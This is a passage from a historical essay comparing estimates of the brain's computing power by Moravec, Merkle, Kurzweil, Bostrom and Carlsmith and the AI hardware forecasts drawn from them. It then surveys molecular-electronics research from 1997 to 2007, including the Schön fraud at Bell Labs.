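The last two rows come from two versions of Moravec's magazine article *Rise of the Robots*. In the 1999 version, he expected the millionfold gap to close in 30 or 40 years. In Scientific American's 2008 version, the gap was down to 10,000-fold and he expected it to close in another 20 or 30 years, so his target date had hardly moved. In both, he wrote that computing power at a given price had doubled every year in the 1990s. At that pace, the first gap would have closed in 20 years and the second in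 13. His longer estimates imply a doubling every 18 months to two years or so, and he did not explain the difference.

Grace thought Moravec had lengthened his forecast because cost reductions had slowed since 1990, but the passage she quotes seems to be about the computers used in robots, which had stopped getting cheaper and become more powerful instead. That is compatible with steady progress per dollar.

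### Is the retina typical?

Scaling the retina's figure up to the size of the brain makes sense only if other nervous tissue does about as much computing for its size. The computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg doubted this in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He described the retina as highly optimised and unusually regular. It also has to be a thin sheet, which puts its cells farther apart, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might do much more computing.

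Moravec agreed that the retina is not typical and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing computer equivalent for it. He thought his estimate might be too high, because vision is so important and the retina so thin that evolution may have packed more computing into it than into other tissue. He thought it might also be too low, because the rest of the brain, unlike the retina, does not have to be transparent, which gave evolution more freedom to improve it.

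Sandberg also preferred to scale by neuron count. The retina has about 10^8 neurons and he estimated 10^11 to 10^12 for the brain, a ratio of 1,000 to 10,000 instead of 100,000. He concluded that Moravec's estimate might be too small, but by his own ratio it is 10 to 100 times too large. Moravec replied that evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, with the same material and energy, so it should maximize computing per unit of volume rather than per neuron. This argument supports scaling by volume when neurons differ greatly in size, as they do between the retina and the brain, but it assumes that evolution has improved all tissue to about the same degree.

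Even the volume ratio is uncertain. The 1998 paper describes a retina less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which is at most 0.05 cubic centimetres, so the brain is at least 30,000 times as large. The 1999 article makes the retina two centimetres across but counts only the tenth of a millimetre that contains image-processing circuits, which it puts at 0.02 grams, so the brain is 75,000 times as heavy. If the light-sensing cells are included, a retina two centimetres across and half a millimetre thick has a volume of about 0.16 cubic centimetres, and the ratio falls to about 10,000.

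Scaling by neuron count with the paper's numbers gives 10^6 MIPS, and scaling by volume gives 10^7 to 10^8. The highest figure is 6.6 doublings above the lowest, or about seven years at one doubling a year. The scaling method therefore matters less than whether the machine costs $1,000 or $1 million.

Moravec's figure for the retina could introduce a bigger error if the retina does more than detect edges and motion. Commenting on jrohwer's student post *Potential for computers to be as intelligent as humans*, the biologist Paul Grobstein objected that Moravec had taken one of the retina's many tasks as representative of the entire nervous system. Grobstein's guess that each neuron sends a million signals per second is about a thousand times too high, but his objection does not depend on it. If a program needed 1,000 instructions at each point to do everything the retina does, the brain estimate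 would rise tenfold.

The method has an advantage over counting neurons or synapses. Another commentator, Paul Hughes, suggested that structures inside neurons also compute and that Moravec had ignored them. Moravec replied that he had measured what the whole retina achieves, so his figure already included every mechanism that contributes to the result, including any inside neurons.

### Faster machines or better ideas

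Moravec's forecasts of intelligent machines assumed that the software would follow the hardware. Many of the best-known AI researchers thought instead that progress was limited by a lack of ideas. By Moravec's account, his adviser John McCarthy, who had named the field, held that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. McCarthy joked that these would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

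In 1976 Moravec complained that influential researchers wanted to model AI on theoretical physics and discover the laws of intelligence before building machines. He compared AI to aviation instead. Flight is extremely hard with a weak engine, but with enough power even a roof shingle will fly, and engineers can improve the design once it is in the air. He also argued that intelligence had evolved separately in octopuses, birds and mammals, so it should not be too hard to construct.

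The history of flight supports Moravec less than he thought. In 1903 Samuel Langley's full-size aircraft, which had an engine of about 52 horsepower, crashed on both of its launches. Nine days after the second crash, the Wright brothers flew with about 12 horsepower. They had enough power, but they had also worked out how to control an aircraft, which Langley had not.

Moravec's best evidence was the history of AI researchers' own computers. In *Power and Presence* he estimated that they used $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 machines in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations later that decade. Computing power per dollar rose about as fast as spending per machine fell, so AI programs had about 1 MIPS throughout, which he compared to the brainpower of an insect. If computer speed limits AI progress, one would expect thirty years at that speed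 to produce disappointing results.

When the stall ended around 1990, results improved. A program called EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. At 1 MIPS the same run would have taken nearly five years. In 1995 a vehicle from Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec worked by then, used a 25-MIPS laptop to steer itself for more than 95% of a drive across the United States. Programs that read printed text relied on hand-coded descriptions of letter shapes at 10 MIPS, but above 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

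This last case suggests that speed and ideas are hard to separate, because faster computers made a different kind of program practical. Moravec expected learning to become more important as computers became more powerful. He imagined factory supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own processor, that would learn from large collections of data and pass the results to many cheaper robots.

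Chess provided a useful comparison because computer makers kept lending chess programmers their best machines. Chess programs rose from a rating of about 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences they could examine grew ten-million-fold. Attributing the whole gain to speed gives about 80 rating points per doubling, but Moravec also credited a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, and better scoring of positions. Włodzisław Duch, a Polish researcher in computational intelligence, objected that chess suits fast machines because its structure is simple. He expected the board game go to be harder for computers, and everyday thinking harder still.

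Hanson objected that the rest of Moravec's evidence came mainly from the fields where his theory was most likely to be true. Progress in chess, vision, speech and handwriting had followed computer speed, but many researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed to need too much computing. These researchers had chosen problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge, and they explained their slow progress by how much knowledge remained to be written down. Duch added that Japan's Fifth Generation project had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform, and little had come of it.

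Hanson also wanted evidence of how powerful the best computer available to any AI researcher was between 1960 and 1990. He thought some researchers had used the Connection Machine, which linked thousands of small processors, before 1990. Moravec had tried one in 1992. Its processors communicated so slowly that his robot program never ran at more than about 40 MIPS, and his desktop computer already delivered 20. That is a good reason not to treat the machine as a fair test, but excluding it leaves little evidence of what AI researchers would have done with a fast, convenient computer before 1990.

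Hanson then argued that if speed was what held AI back, funders should dismiss most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec considered a case with 1,000 researchers, each with a 100-MIPS computer whose power doubled every year and would reach 10^8 MIPS in year 20. Dismissing half of the researchers would pay for computers twice as powerful for the rest and save one year, and keeping only ten would bring the date forward to year 14. But he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time. Hanson replied that unless large teams are inefficient, it would be best to stop research at once and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap.

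The exchange shows that Moravec did not believe computer speed alone was enough for AI. He thought it also took a great deal of experimenting, which slow computers limited. He conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few people suddenly received enormous computers. Neither he nor Hanson could say how many experiments were necessary.

Moravec had the better case on perception. Eyes and ears take in megabytes of data per second. A 1 MIPS computer can execute only about one instruction for each byte of a one-megabyte-per-second stream, and Moravec estimated that finding an edge at a single point takes 100. His essay *Ripples and Puddles* grants that small computers could seem adequate for reasoning but calls the idea "preposterous for sensing". No theory of intelligence would have let a PDP-10 see as people do in real time unless it also greatly reduced the computing needed. For reasoning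 and common sense, the evidence before 2000 did not settle whether speed or knowledge was the main obstacle.

Moravec said that if he was wrong, people would eventually find abilities that robots still lacked after their computers had enough power to match the whole brain. His predictions for simpler robots could be tested sooner, but he later raised his estimate of the computing power they needed. In 1999 he thought that 1,000 MIPS, which he equated with a guppy, would be enough to guide working robots reliably through unfamiliar buildings. In 2008, when ordinary personal computers had reached 10,000 MIPS, he gave that figure for both the guppy and the robot.

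## 1989–2020: estimates from synapses, energy and simulation

Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at 10^14 operations per second by scaling up from the retina. Other forecasters started from the whole brain, using its energy supply, its synapses or the computation needed to simulate it. Their early figures were mostly within a factor of a few thousand of his. Estimates rose by many more orders of magnitude when researchers considered how much of a neuron's chemistry a simulation would have to include.

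### Energy per nerve impulse

The computer scientist Ralph Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, divided the energy the brain uses each second by the energy of one basic operation. The operation he chose was the movement of a nerve impulse one millimetre along an axon. Many axons have a fatty sheath with a gap about every millimetre, and the impulse jumps from gap to gap. The axon's membrane stores electric charge, and each passing impulse discharges a stretch of it that the cell must then recharge. He estimated that one gap and the sheathed stretch next to it have a capacitance of 9 × 10^-13 farads and an effective voltage of 0.11 volts:

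½ × (0.11 volts)² × 9 × 10^-13 farads = 5 × 10^-15 joules

He put the brain's consumption at 25 watts and rounded it down to 10, because much of the energy does no useful computing:

10 watts ÷ 5 × 10^-15 joules = 2 × 10^15 jumps per second

He still had to convert jumps into synaptic operations. A person can recognise a picture in about a tenth of a second. Each synapse delays the signal by about a thousandth of a second, so the signal can pass through at most 100 in a row. It travels about 100 millimetres in that time, so he assumed one synapse per millimetre.

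This conversion is the weakest step, because it follows a single path through the brain. An axon branches, so one impulse reaches many synapses in parallel. If an axon has several thousand synapses on a few centimetres of branches, it has about a hundred per millimetre, which would raise the estimate a hundredfold. But axons without a sheath use more energy per millimetre, as Merkle pointed out, so the two errors partly cancel.

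He also checked the result in two other ways. First, he multiplied 10^15 synapses by 10 impulses a second to get 10^16 operations per second. Second, he assumed that the retina performs 100 additions, 100 times a second, for each of the million fibres in the optic nerve, or 10^10 additions per second. He multiplied this by 100 to 10,000, assuming the brain has that many times as many neurons as the retina, and got 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second. He concluded that the brain performs between 10^13 and 10^16 operations per second.

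Merkle said only that matching hardware would arrive "soon". IBM was then building a machine called the TF-1, which he expected to reach 10^12 FLOP/s in 1991, a tenth of his lowest estimate for the brain. He expected mature nanotechnology to eventually produce a desktop computer that could perform 10^25 gate operations per second, equivalent to between a billion and a trillion people. That comparison treats one gate operation as one synaptic operation. Adding even two eight-bit numbers takes about 40 gate operations, so the comparison is probably too generous by a factor of at least 40.

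### Neurons, connections and firing rate

Ray Kurzweil (1992), in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, a column for Library Journal, used a simpler multiplication:

10^11 neurons × 1,000 connections × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

The firing rate is the doubtful number because it is far above the average. At one spike per second, the top of Carlsmith's preferred range, the same numbers of neurons and connections give an estimate of 10^14.

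For the machine, Kurzweil used the Ricoh RN100, a special-purpose computer for running artificial neural networks. It processed 128 million connections a second, about 150 million times too slow to match the brain. Closing that gap would take 27 doublings. At the 18 months per doubling that he quoted for Moore's law, that would have taken 41 years, until 2033. He expected it to take only 20 years, and gave 2012 as the date when a personal neural computer would match the brain's speed.

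He got the earlier date by counting two improvements. He argued that the number of computing elements and the speed of each element both double every 18 months. A neural computer uses all its elements at the same time, so its power should quadruple over that period, equivalent to doubling every nine months. His evidence was a new Ricoh machine that was 12 times as fast as the one from two years earlier, whereas his rule predicted a factor of about six. But one manufacturer's progress over two years is weak evidence for a trend that had to last for 20.

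Memory would take longer, until 2019, because it gained only from the growing number of elements. He assumed that the brain stores 10^14 values, one at each synapse. Eighteen doublings in 27 years implies a starting point of about 400 million values, or 400 megabytes at one byte each. That was the size of a large hard disk in 1992, while a typical personal computer had a few megabytes of main memory. Starting from four megabytes would add ten years.

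Kurzweil expected chipmakers to keep up the pace by stacking thousands of layers of circuits into cubes. Later in the twenty-first century, he wrote, manufacturers would grow circuits like crystals and computers would work at the molecular level. He predicted that by 2040 a personal computer would simulate 10,000 brains, each running 10,000 times as fast as a real one. These figures match his rule, since the number of brains and their speed could each double 14 times in the 21 years after 2019, an increase of about 16,000 times. He therefore needed molecular circuits only for his forecasts for the decades after machines matched the brain, not for the dates of 2012 and 2019.

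He thought an intelligent machine would need the right organisation and, like a person, a long period of learning, as well as speed and memory. He hoped scanners would eventually reveal the brain's wiring so that engineers could copy its general plan.

Kurzweil kept the estimate of 2 × 10^16 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) but expected a $1,000 computer to reach it in 2019. He had slowed his assumed pace for neural computers to one doubling a year. Applying that pace to the gap he gave in 1992 also produces 2019, so the slower pace is enough to explain the seven-year delay.

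In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil distinguished between matching a brain's abilities and copying a particular person. Carlsmith quotes his calculations. The brain has 10^14 connections, and a neuron needs five thousandths of a second to reset, which gives about 10^16 synaptic events per second. Because dendrites may combine their inputs in complicated ways, Kurzweil allowed 1,000 calculations per event, or 10^19 per second, for a simulation detailed enough to preserve someone's personality. Existing simulations of brain regions suggested that matching abilities alone would take far fewer. A model of part of the cerebellum used 10^8 calculations per second for 10,000 neurons, which scales to 10^15 for 10^11 neurons. Scaling up from models of how the brain locates sounds gave 10^14.

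Kurzweil used 10^16 calculations per second as a cautious figure for matching human abilities, and expected that much computing power to cost $1,000 by about 2020. He thought copying a personality would take a thousand times as much, or about ten more doublings. In a 2012 book he lowered his estimate to 10^14, the same as Moravec's, based on the computing needed to imitate the cortex's "pattern recognizers", small groups of neurons that he believed each detect one pattern.

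### A range of dates and an AI timeline

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used two methods to set the ends of a range. He took Moravec's 10^14 as the lower end and calculated the upper end from synapses:

10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals per second × 5 bits = 2.5 × 10^17 bits per second

He wrote this as 10^17 operations per second. He thought the true figure could not be much higher but might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise. Like Moravec, he thought a program might also reproduce the work of whole groups of neurons without simulating each one.

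Bostrom tracked the fastest supercomputer, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil tracked cheap personal machines. In December 1997 the fastest supercomputer could perform 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second, about six doublings short of his lower estimate for the brain and 16 short of the upper one. Assuming that speed doubled every 12 or 18 months, he expected supercomputers to reach the lower estimate between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might wait up to ten years longer for access to such a machine. He thought Moore's law was a reliable guide for only about 15 years, so his later dates depended on technologies that manufacturers had not yet chosen.

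His AI timeline also depended on when the software would be ready. His "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough about the brain's learning rules and initial structure by about 2012. He reasoned that the cortex seems to start out as a general-purpose learning system. When experimenters redirected visual signals to the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, that area became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age can use the visual cortex to read Braille. If experience organises most of the cortex, programmers might need only a few learning rules and a rough initial plan.

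These experiments are good evidence that the cortex is flexible, but they do not show how long it will take to discover the rules. Bostrom also thought that backpropagation, the usual method of training artificial neural networks, worked well only up to a few thousand neurons, but AI companies now use it to train networks with many billions of adjustable connections.

Bostrom added four postscripts comparing his forecast with later events. In the first two, from 1998 and 2000, he reported IBM's plans for larger supercomputers, and in the second he added that hardware was improving somewhat faster than he had expected. In October 2005 he reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second, passing Moravec's estimate within the period Bostrom had forecast. He knew of no dramatic breakthrough in general AI.

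The 2005 postscript also gives a much higher estimate for the brain. The Blue Brain project, run by IBM and a Swiss university, planned to simulate 10,000 neurons in detail on a computer performing 2.28 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Bostrom calculated that a whole brain would need about 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. At the project's rate, that is enough for only about ten billion neurons, and the 10^11 he had assumed in 1998 would need ten times as much. Between 1997 and 2005 the fastest supercomputer became about 170 times as fast, but the highest estimate he discussed became 200 times as large, so by that measure computers were no closer to matching the brain.

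A successful simulation would show only that this much was enough, and Bostrom did not say that a machine would need it. In the last postscript, from March 2008, he explained that he had presented the case for superhuman AI arriving in the first third of the century without denying that there was a case against it. Overall, he put the chance of superhuman AI by 2033 at less than 50%.

### The cost of detail

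Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) estimated the computing needed to simulate a brain at several levels of detail. Carlsmith reports their figures. A model of the average activity of groups of neurons needs 10^15 FLOP/s. A spiking neural network, which simulates the spikes of individual neurons, needs 10^18. Including the small molecules involved in each cell's metabolism raises the figure to 10^25. Tracking the states of groups of proteins takes 10^27, and following the random behavior of single molecules takes 10^43.

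In an informal poll at a workshop on brain simulation, most participants chose a level of detail between spiking networks and metabolism as sufficient. The computing power required varies by a factor of ten million across that range, and the participants were not a representative sample of neuroscientists.

Even the figure for spiking networks is 1,000 times Carlsmith's highest count of synaptic events. Much of the difference comes from how often a program updates each synapse. A program that updates all 10^14 to 10^15 synapses every millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived, performs 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second. One that updates a synapse only when a spike arrives performs 10^13 to 10^15. Two researchers who agree on how often neurons fire can therefore produce estimates that differ by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

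In practice the saving may be smaller. In 2009, IBM researchers wrote a simulator that updated neurons at every step but synapses only when spikes arrived. They still estimated that running a human brain in real time would take more than 10^18 FLOP/s. Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain project, also estimated 10^18 FLOP/s for a very detailed simulation, and about 4 × 10^29 for one that included every molecule.

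The computing power a simulation needs depends on which details it includes. A machine may be able to perform a brain's tasks without simulating every protein, just as one can predict a river's course without tracking every water molecule. But neuroscientists do not know which details they can leave out, so they cannot say which of these figures applies.

### Four ways to estimate what is enough

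Carlsmith tried to choose among the published figures. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods.

He called the first the mechanistic method, and gave it the most weight. It counts only processes that affect the signals one cell sends to another. A program can then leave out or summarise a cell's internal chemistry, provided that it produces the same signals. For synapses, the calculation is

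10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving per second × 1 to 100 FLOPs each = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

The low end includes only adding the synapse's weight. The allowance of 100 FLOPs also covers complications such as the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, which one engineer had estimated at 40 FLOPs.

The program must also calculate when each neuron fires. This can take substantial computation, even though a brain has thousands of times as many synapses as neurons. The program may have to check each neuron 1,000 times a second, while a typical synapse receives no more than about one spike a second. For 10^11 neurons, a very simple rule applied every hundredth of a second requires 10^13 FLOP/s. A model by Izhikevich that reproduces many kinds of firing pattern requires about 10^15. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the flow of charged particles through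 a neuron's membrane, requires about 10^17, but Carlsmith thought it was more detailed than necessary.

He guessed that learning would cost another 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike, which leaves the range about the same. He was less sure of this, since nobody knows how the brain learns. He didn't expect slower chemical signals, electric fields or the non-neuronal cells called glia to add much, because most of these signals are slower, less precisely aimed or less common than spikes. Glia also use little energy, since by one estimate a non-neuronal cell in the human brain uses only about 3% as much as a neuron.

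A study by Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) suggests a far higher total. They trained an artificial neural network to predict the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron, and needed seven layers of artificial neurons to do it accurately. Running this network takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, or about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for a brain of 10^11 neurons. When they removed one type of receptor from the model neuron, a much smaller network with a single hidden layer was enough.

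Carlsmith took the result seriously but did not raise his range to include it. He noted that a more thorough search might find a smaller network, and that the researchers had tried to predict voltages and individual spikes very precisely. Predicting something can also take more computing than the thing itself performs. His example was a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but could not be used as one. This is a good reason not to treat 10^21 as a measure of what neurons achieve, though some of the complexity may still matter.

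The functional method, which Moravec had used, takes the computing power a program needs to do the work of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. The earlier functional estimates that Carlsmith lists run from 10^12 to 10^15 operations per second. Estimates based on recent neural networks that predict the output of individual retinal cells are higher. At 10^7 FLOP/s for each of the million cells that feed the optic nerve, the retina would need 10^13 FLOP/s, or 10,000 times Moravec's figure for the retina. This could be a large overestimate, because neighbouring cells use much of the same input and a program could share the work between them. Carlsmith gave the functional method less weight than the mechanistic one, partly because the retina may differ from the rest of the brain. But he thought comparisons with the visual cortex were weak evidence that his range was not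 much too low.

The limit method uses the brain's power and the Landauer bound to set a ceiling:

20 watts ÷ 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit erased = 7 × 10^21 bits erased per second

Sandberg had published a figure of 1.6 × 10^22 in 2016, but he used 1.3 × 10^-21 joules for the bound at body temperature, less than half the correct value. Both the limit method and Merkle's calculation divide power by energy, but Merkle used the energy of a real nerve impulse, which is nearly two million times the bound. The ceiling applies to FLOP/s only if the brain does nothing useful without erasing bits and if replacing each erasure takes no more than about one FLOP. Carlsmith did not find the argument conclusive, but he thought a machine was unlikely to need more than the ceiling.

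The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts, used a benchmark called TEPS, which measures how many links in a large network a machine can follow per second. It put the brain at between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. The few computers it examined had about 1.7 billion TEPS for each trillion FLOP/s. If brains had the same ratio, they would perform roughly 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. There is no strong reason to think they do, since computer designers choose how to balance arithmetic and communication. Carlsmith had not checked these estimates and included them mainly to encourage more work.

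Carlsmith thought 10^15 FLOP/s was probably enough, and he saw less than a 10% chance that a machine would need more than 10^21 FLOP/s. These were his personal judgments, and he warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have been unusually sympathetic to low estimates.

### What the spread means in years

The main estimates, in operations per second, compare as follows:

| Author | Year | Method | Brain estimate | Date given for hardware |
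|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle | 1989 | energy per nerve impulse, with two checks | 10^13 to 10^16 | "soon" |
| Kurzweil | 1992 | neurons × connections × firing rate | 2 × 10^16 | 2012, personal neural computer |
| Moravec | 1998 | retina, scaled by volume | 10^14 | 2020s, $1,000 computer |
| Bostrom | 1998 | retina for the low end, synapses for the high end | 10^14 to 10^17 | 2004–2008 to 2015–2024, supercomputer |
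| Kurzweil | 1999 | as in 1992 | 2 × 10^16 | 2019, $1,000 computer |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | synapses and models of brain regions | 10^16 for abilities, 10^19 for a personality | about 2020 for 10^16, $1,000 computer |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2008 | simulation at a chosen level of detail | 10^15 to 10^43 | differs by level |
| Carlsmith | 2020 | four methods | 10^13 to 10^17 | none |

Moravec's estimate of 10^14 and the estimate of 10^18 for a spiking network differ by a factor of 10,000, or about 13 doublings, as do the two ends of Carlsmith's range. At one to two years per doubling, choosing the higher figure delays the hardware date by 13 to 27 years. That much uncertainty is tolerable in a forecast, but the delay could move the date past the end of someone's career.

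The more detailed simulations are much harder to forecast. Going from 10^18 to 10^25 operations per second takes another 23 doublings, or 23 years at one year per doubling and 47 years at two. Doubling times are no longer useful at 10^43, because no conventional computer could simulate a brain in real time at that level. Even if each operation erased only a single bit at the Landauer bound, the computer would use 3 × 10^22 watts, more than 100,000 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

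Many of the estimates between 10^14 and 10^17 share the same assumptions, so they support one another less than they appear to. Carlsmith lists nine authors who multiplied the number of synapses by a firing rate. Their results range from 10^12 to 10^17, mainly because they used different numbers for these two quantities. If the method is wrong, all nine estimates are wrong. Bostrom's lower figure is Moravec's estimate, so it is not independent support.

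The easiest way to improve these estimates would be to get better evidence on firing rates. Kurzweil's 200 spikes per second and Bostrom's 100 are at least 100 times what the brain's energy supply seems to allow. The number of operations per spike is harder to determine. Experimenters cannot yet record or control all the inputs to a single neuron in a living brain, so they cannot test whether a simple model responds as the neuron would.

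Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a more direct test, in which experimenters would try to train a single cortical neuron to recognise handwritten digits. This should be possible if one neuron is as capable as a seven-layer network. Success would be strong evidence for the higher estimates, but failure would be harder to interpret, since the experimenters might have used the wrong training method.

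Another approach is to build a full working simulation of a very simple animal. Researchers could then remove details one at a time to see which removals change its behavior. Stephen Larson, who works on simulating the worm *C. elegans*, suggested this to Carlsmith.

More data may not be enough, however. Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the usual methods of neuroscience to a simulation of a simple 1970s microprocessor, in which they could observe and change anything. They found patterns in the chip's activity, but the methods did not reveal how it processes information.

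For now, estimates depend partly on what researchers assume by default. Some of the experts Carlsmith interviewed assumed that simple models were adequate until someone showed otherwise, while others wanted evidence that biological detail could be left out. He argued that ignorance alone does not justify a high estimate, because being unable to rule out a number does not make it the best guess. That is reasonable when choosing a single figure, but a forecaster giving a range of dates still has to allow for the higher estimates.

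### Whether operations are the right thing to count

By June 1989, a reader named Thomas Donaldson was already questioning the purpose of these estimates. Merkle quoted him that month in an online post, *Re: Brain Computational Memory Limits*. Donaldson thought the figure might be wrong by a factor of ten but considered that trivial. He wanted to know what an estimate of the brain's computational power signified.

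One objection is that brains do not perform arithmetic on numbers one operation at a time, so there is no fact about how many FLOP/s a brain is "equivalent" to. Carlsmith largely accepts this. He compares the problem to building a brick bridge that carries the same traffic as an existing steel one. It makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is equivalent to, but one can ask how many bricks would be enough for the new bridge, and studying the old one can help answer that. Similarly, his estimates assume only that a computer performing enough FLOPs could produce the same outputs as a brain from the same inputs, not that neurons perform FLOPs.

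This reply makes the question clearer but limits what a forecaster can learn from the answer, because even if 100,000 bricks are enough, a cleverer design might use 10,000. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If he is right, no design could match the brain on those tasks with far less computing. Carlsmith did not investigate this claim.

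A second objection is that a computer also needs enough memory and quick access to it. Carlsmith again agrees, and says that FLOP/s are often not what limits brain simulations or AI systems. His estimates assume that nothing else prevents the machine from using all its processing power. A computer that passes 10^15 FLOP/s might therefore still be unable to do what a brain does, even with perfect software.

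He also distinguishes the computing power that would be enough in principle from the power needed by a program that engineers could find. An ideal program might run on a modest computer, but if nobody can discover it, people will have to use a less efficient one that needs a larger computer. The second quantity matters more for an AI timeline, and it depends on how researchers search for programs as well as on how the brain works.

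## 1997–2026: what became of molecular switches, and what silicon reached

Molecular switches were designs on paper in 1992, but within a few years chemists and physicists were building them. In *Computing With Molecules* (2000), the physicist Mark Reed and the chemist James Tour connected this work with machine intelligence, writing that few researchers, if any, believed silicon circuits would become dense and complex enough for true cognitive abilities. They also reported that many experts expected the cost of factories to end the growth in chips' processing power by about 2015.

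### One molecule between gold contacts

To measure the current through a single molecule, an experimenter needs two electrodes about a nanometre apart. Reed, Zhou and colleagues (1997), in *Conductance of a Molecular Junction*, used a break junction, a thin metal bridge on a flexible base. Bending the base stretches the bridge until it snaps, and further bending adjusts the gap. Their molecule was a ring of six carbon atoms with a sulfur atom at each end. Sulfur bonds strongly to gold, so the molecule bonded to both broken ends of the gold bridge. At room temperature, little current flowed below about 0.7 volts. At 5 volts, according to Reed and Tour, the molecule carried about 0.2 microamperes, or roughly a trillion electrons a second.

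This was a wire and could not switch anything. It was also hard to know exactly what the experimenters had measured. Heath and Ratner (2003) admired such experiments in *Molecular Electronics* but warned that small structural differences between devices cause large changes in current.

At 5 volts the molecule used a microwatt, so a trillion of them would have used a megawatt. A practical switch would need far less power. Reed and Tour estimated a minimum of 50 picowatts (trillionths of a watt) at half a billion cycles a second, which is 10^-19 joules per cycle, or about 35 times the Landauer bound. On that basis they thought heat would allow roughly 100,000 times as many molecular devices on a chip as silicon transistors. Processors then had about ten million transistors, so the limit was around 10^12 devices per chip.

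### Switches in a grid

In 1999 a group from Hewlett-Packard (HP) and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) announced the first logic gates made from molecular switches. *Electronically Configurable Molecular-Based Logic Gates*, by Collier, Wong and colleagues, describes switches made by placing a layer of rotaxanes between metal electrodes. A rotaxane is a rod-shaped molecule with a ring threaded onto it. Each switch started out closed and opened permanently when a voltage stripped electrons from its molecules. The group connected several switches to make "and" and "or" gates, whose high and low currents differed by factors of 15 and 30.

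Each switch contained several million molecules and, like a fuse, could change only once. The gates also could not strengthen a signal, a weakness they shared with circuits of Aviram and Ratner's rectifiers. Even so, James Heath, who led the UCLA team, told the Los Angeles Times that he hoped to fit the computing power of 100 workstations into a grain of sand in about a decade.

Reusable switches soon followed. Collier, Mattersteig and colleagues, in *A [2]catenane-based solid state electronically reconfigurable switch*, built one from molecules made of two interlocked rings. It opened at two volts in one direction, closed at two volts in the other, and could be read at a tenth of a volt. Reed and Tour made a different switch from about 1,000 molecules in a hole 30 nanometres wide. A modified version stored a bit for nearly ten minutes, while an ordinary memory chip loses its bits within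 milliseconds unless it refreshes them.

The HP and UCLA researchers arranged their switches in a crossbar, a grid in which one set of parallel wires crosses another and molecules fill the gap at each crossing. A crossbar is simple to make and tolerates faults, because a computer can test the crossings and avoid the bad ones. It also offered a way around the fact that ordinary chipmaking methods could not connect a separate wire to every nanowire. Heath and Ratner described a scheme in which each nanowire has its own pattern of contacts with a few pairs of much wider wires. Ten pairs can select any one of 1,024 (2^10) nanowires.

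By 2002 HP had built a 64-bit crossbar memory that fit in a square micron. Semiconductor Digest's *HP builds molecular memory with unprecedented density* (2002) reported that Stanley Williams, who led the work, expected to commercialise the technology in five years, starting with memory for digital cameras. A year later his group had 25 scientists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Reinventing the Transistor* (2003).

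### The Schön fraud

Because none of these switches had gain, Reed and Tour considered a molecular transistor the most important missing part. In 2001 Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, claimed to have made one. Physics World reported that a voltage on a third electrode controlled the current through his layer of molecules. At low temperatures the conductance rose in steps, which suggested that each molecule acted as a separate transistor.

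Other physicists then noticed that Schön had published identical curves for different experiments. A committee appointed by Bell Labs concluded in September 2002 that he had committed misconduct in 16 of the 24 cases it examined. He had reused data, replaced measurements with curves calculated from formulas, and kept almost no original records. Bell Labs dismissed him, and journals retracted his papers, including those on molecular transistors.

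Other groups did make transistors from single molecules. One from 2000 used a ball of 60 carbon atoms and could change the current by a factor of about 300. But a computer needs millions of nearly identical transistors, each able to drive the next, and nobody had come close to making those from molecules.

### A memory the size of a white blood cell

The largest molecular circuit of the period was a memory that Heath's group, by then at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), built with UCLA chemists in 2007. It had 400 silicon wires crossing 400 metal ones, with the wires in each set 33 nanometres apart. Each of the 160,000 crossings could store a bit. Chemistry World's *Rotaxanes race towards molecular RAM* explains that the positively charged ring on each rotaxane normally sits at one end of the rod, where the molecule conducts poorly, representing a 0. Removing electrons from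 that end makes it positively charged too, so it repels the ring to the other end, where the molecule conducts better, representing a 1. Chemistry World reports about 100 molecules at each crossing, while the news site Nanowerk reports about 300.

The memory held 10^11 bits per square centimetre, a density that chipmakers did not expect to reach with ordinary working memory until about 2020. But Scientific American's *Futuristic High-Density Molecular Memory Chip Unveiled* reported that the crossings switched slowly, lost their data after nearly an hour and usually broke after being switched about ten times. The wires were so close together that the team had to switch the crossings in groups of nine. Many crossings were faulty, though the researchers could find the working ones and use only those.

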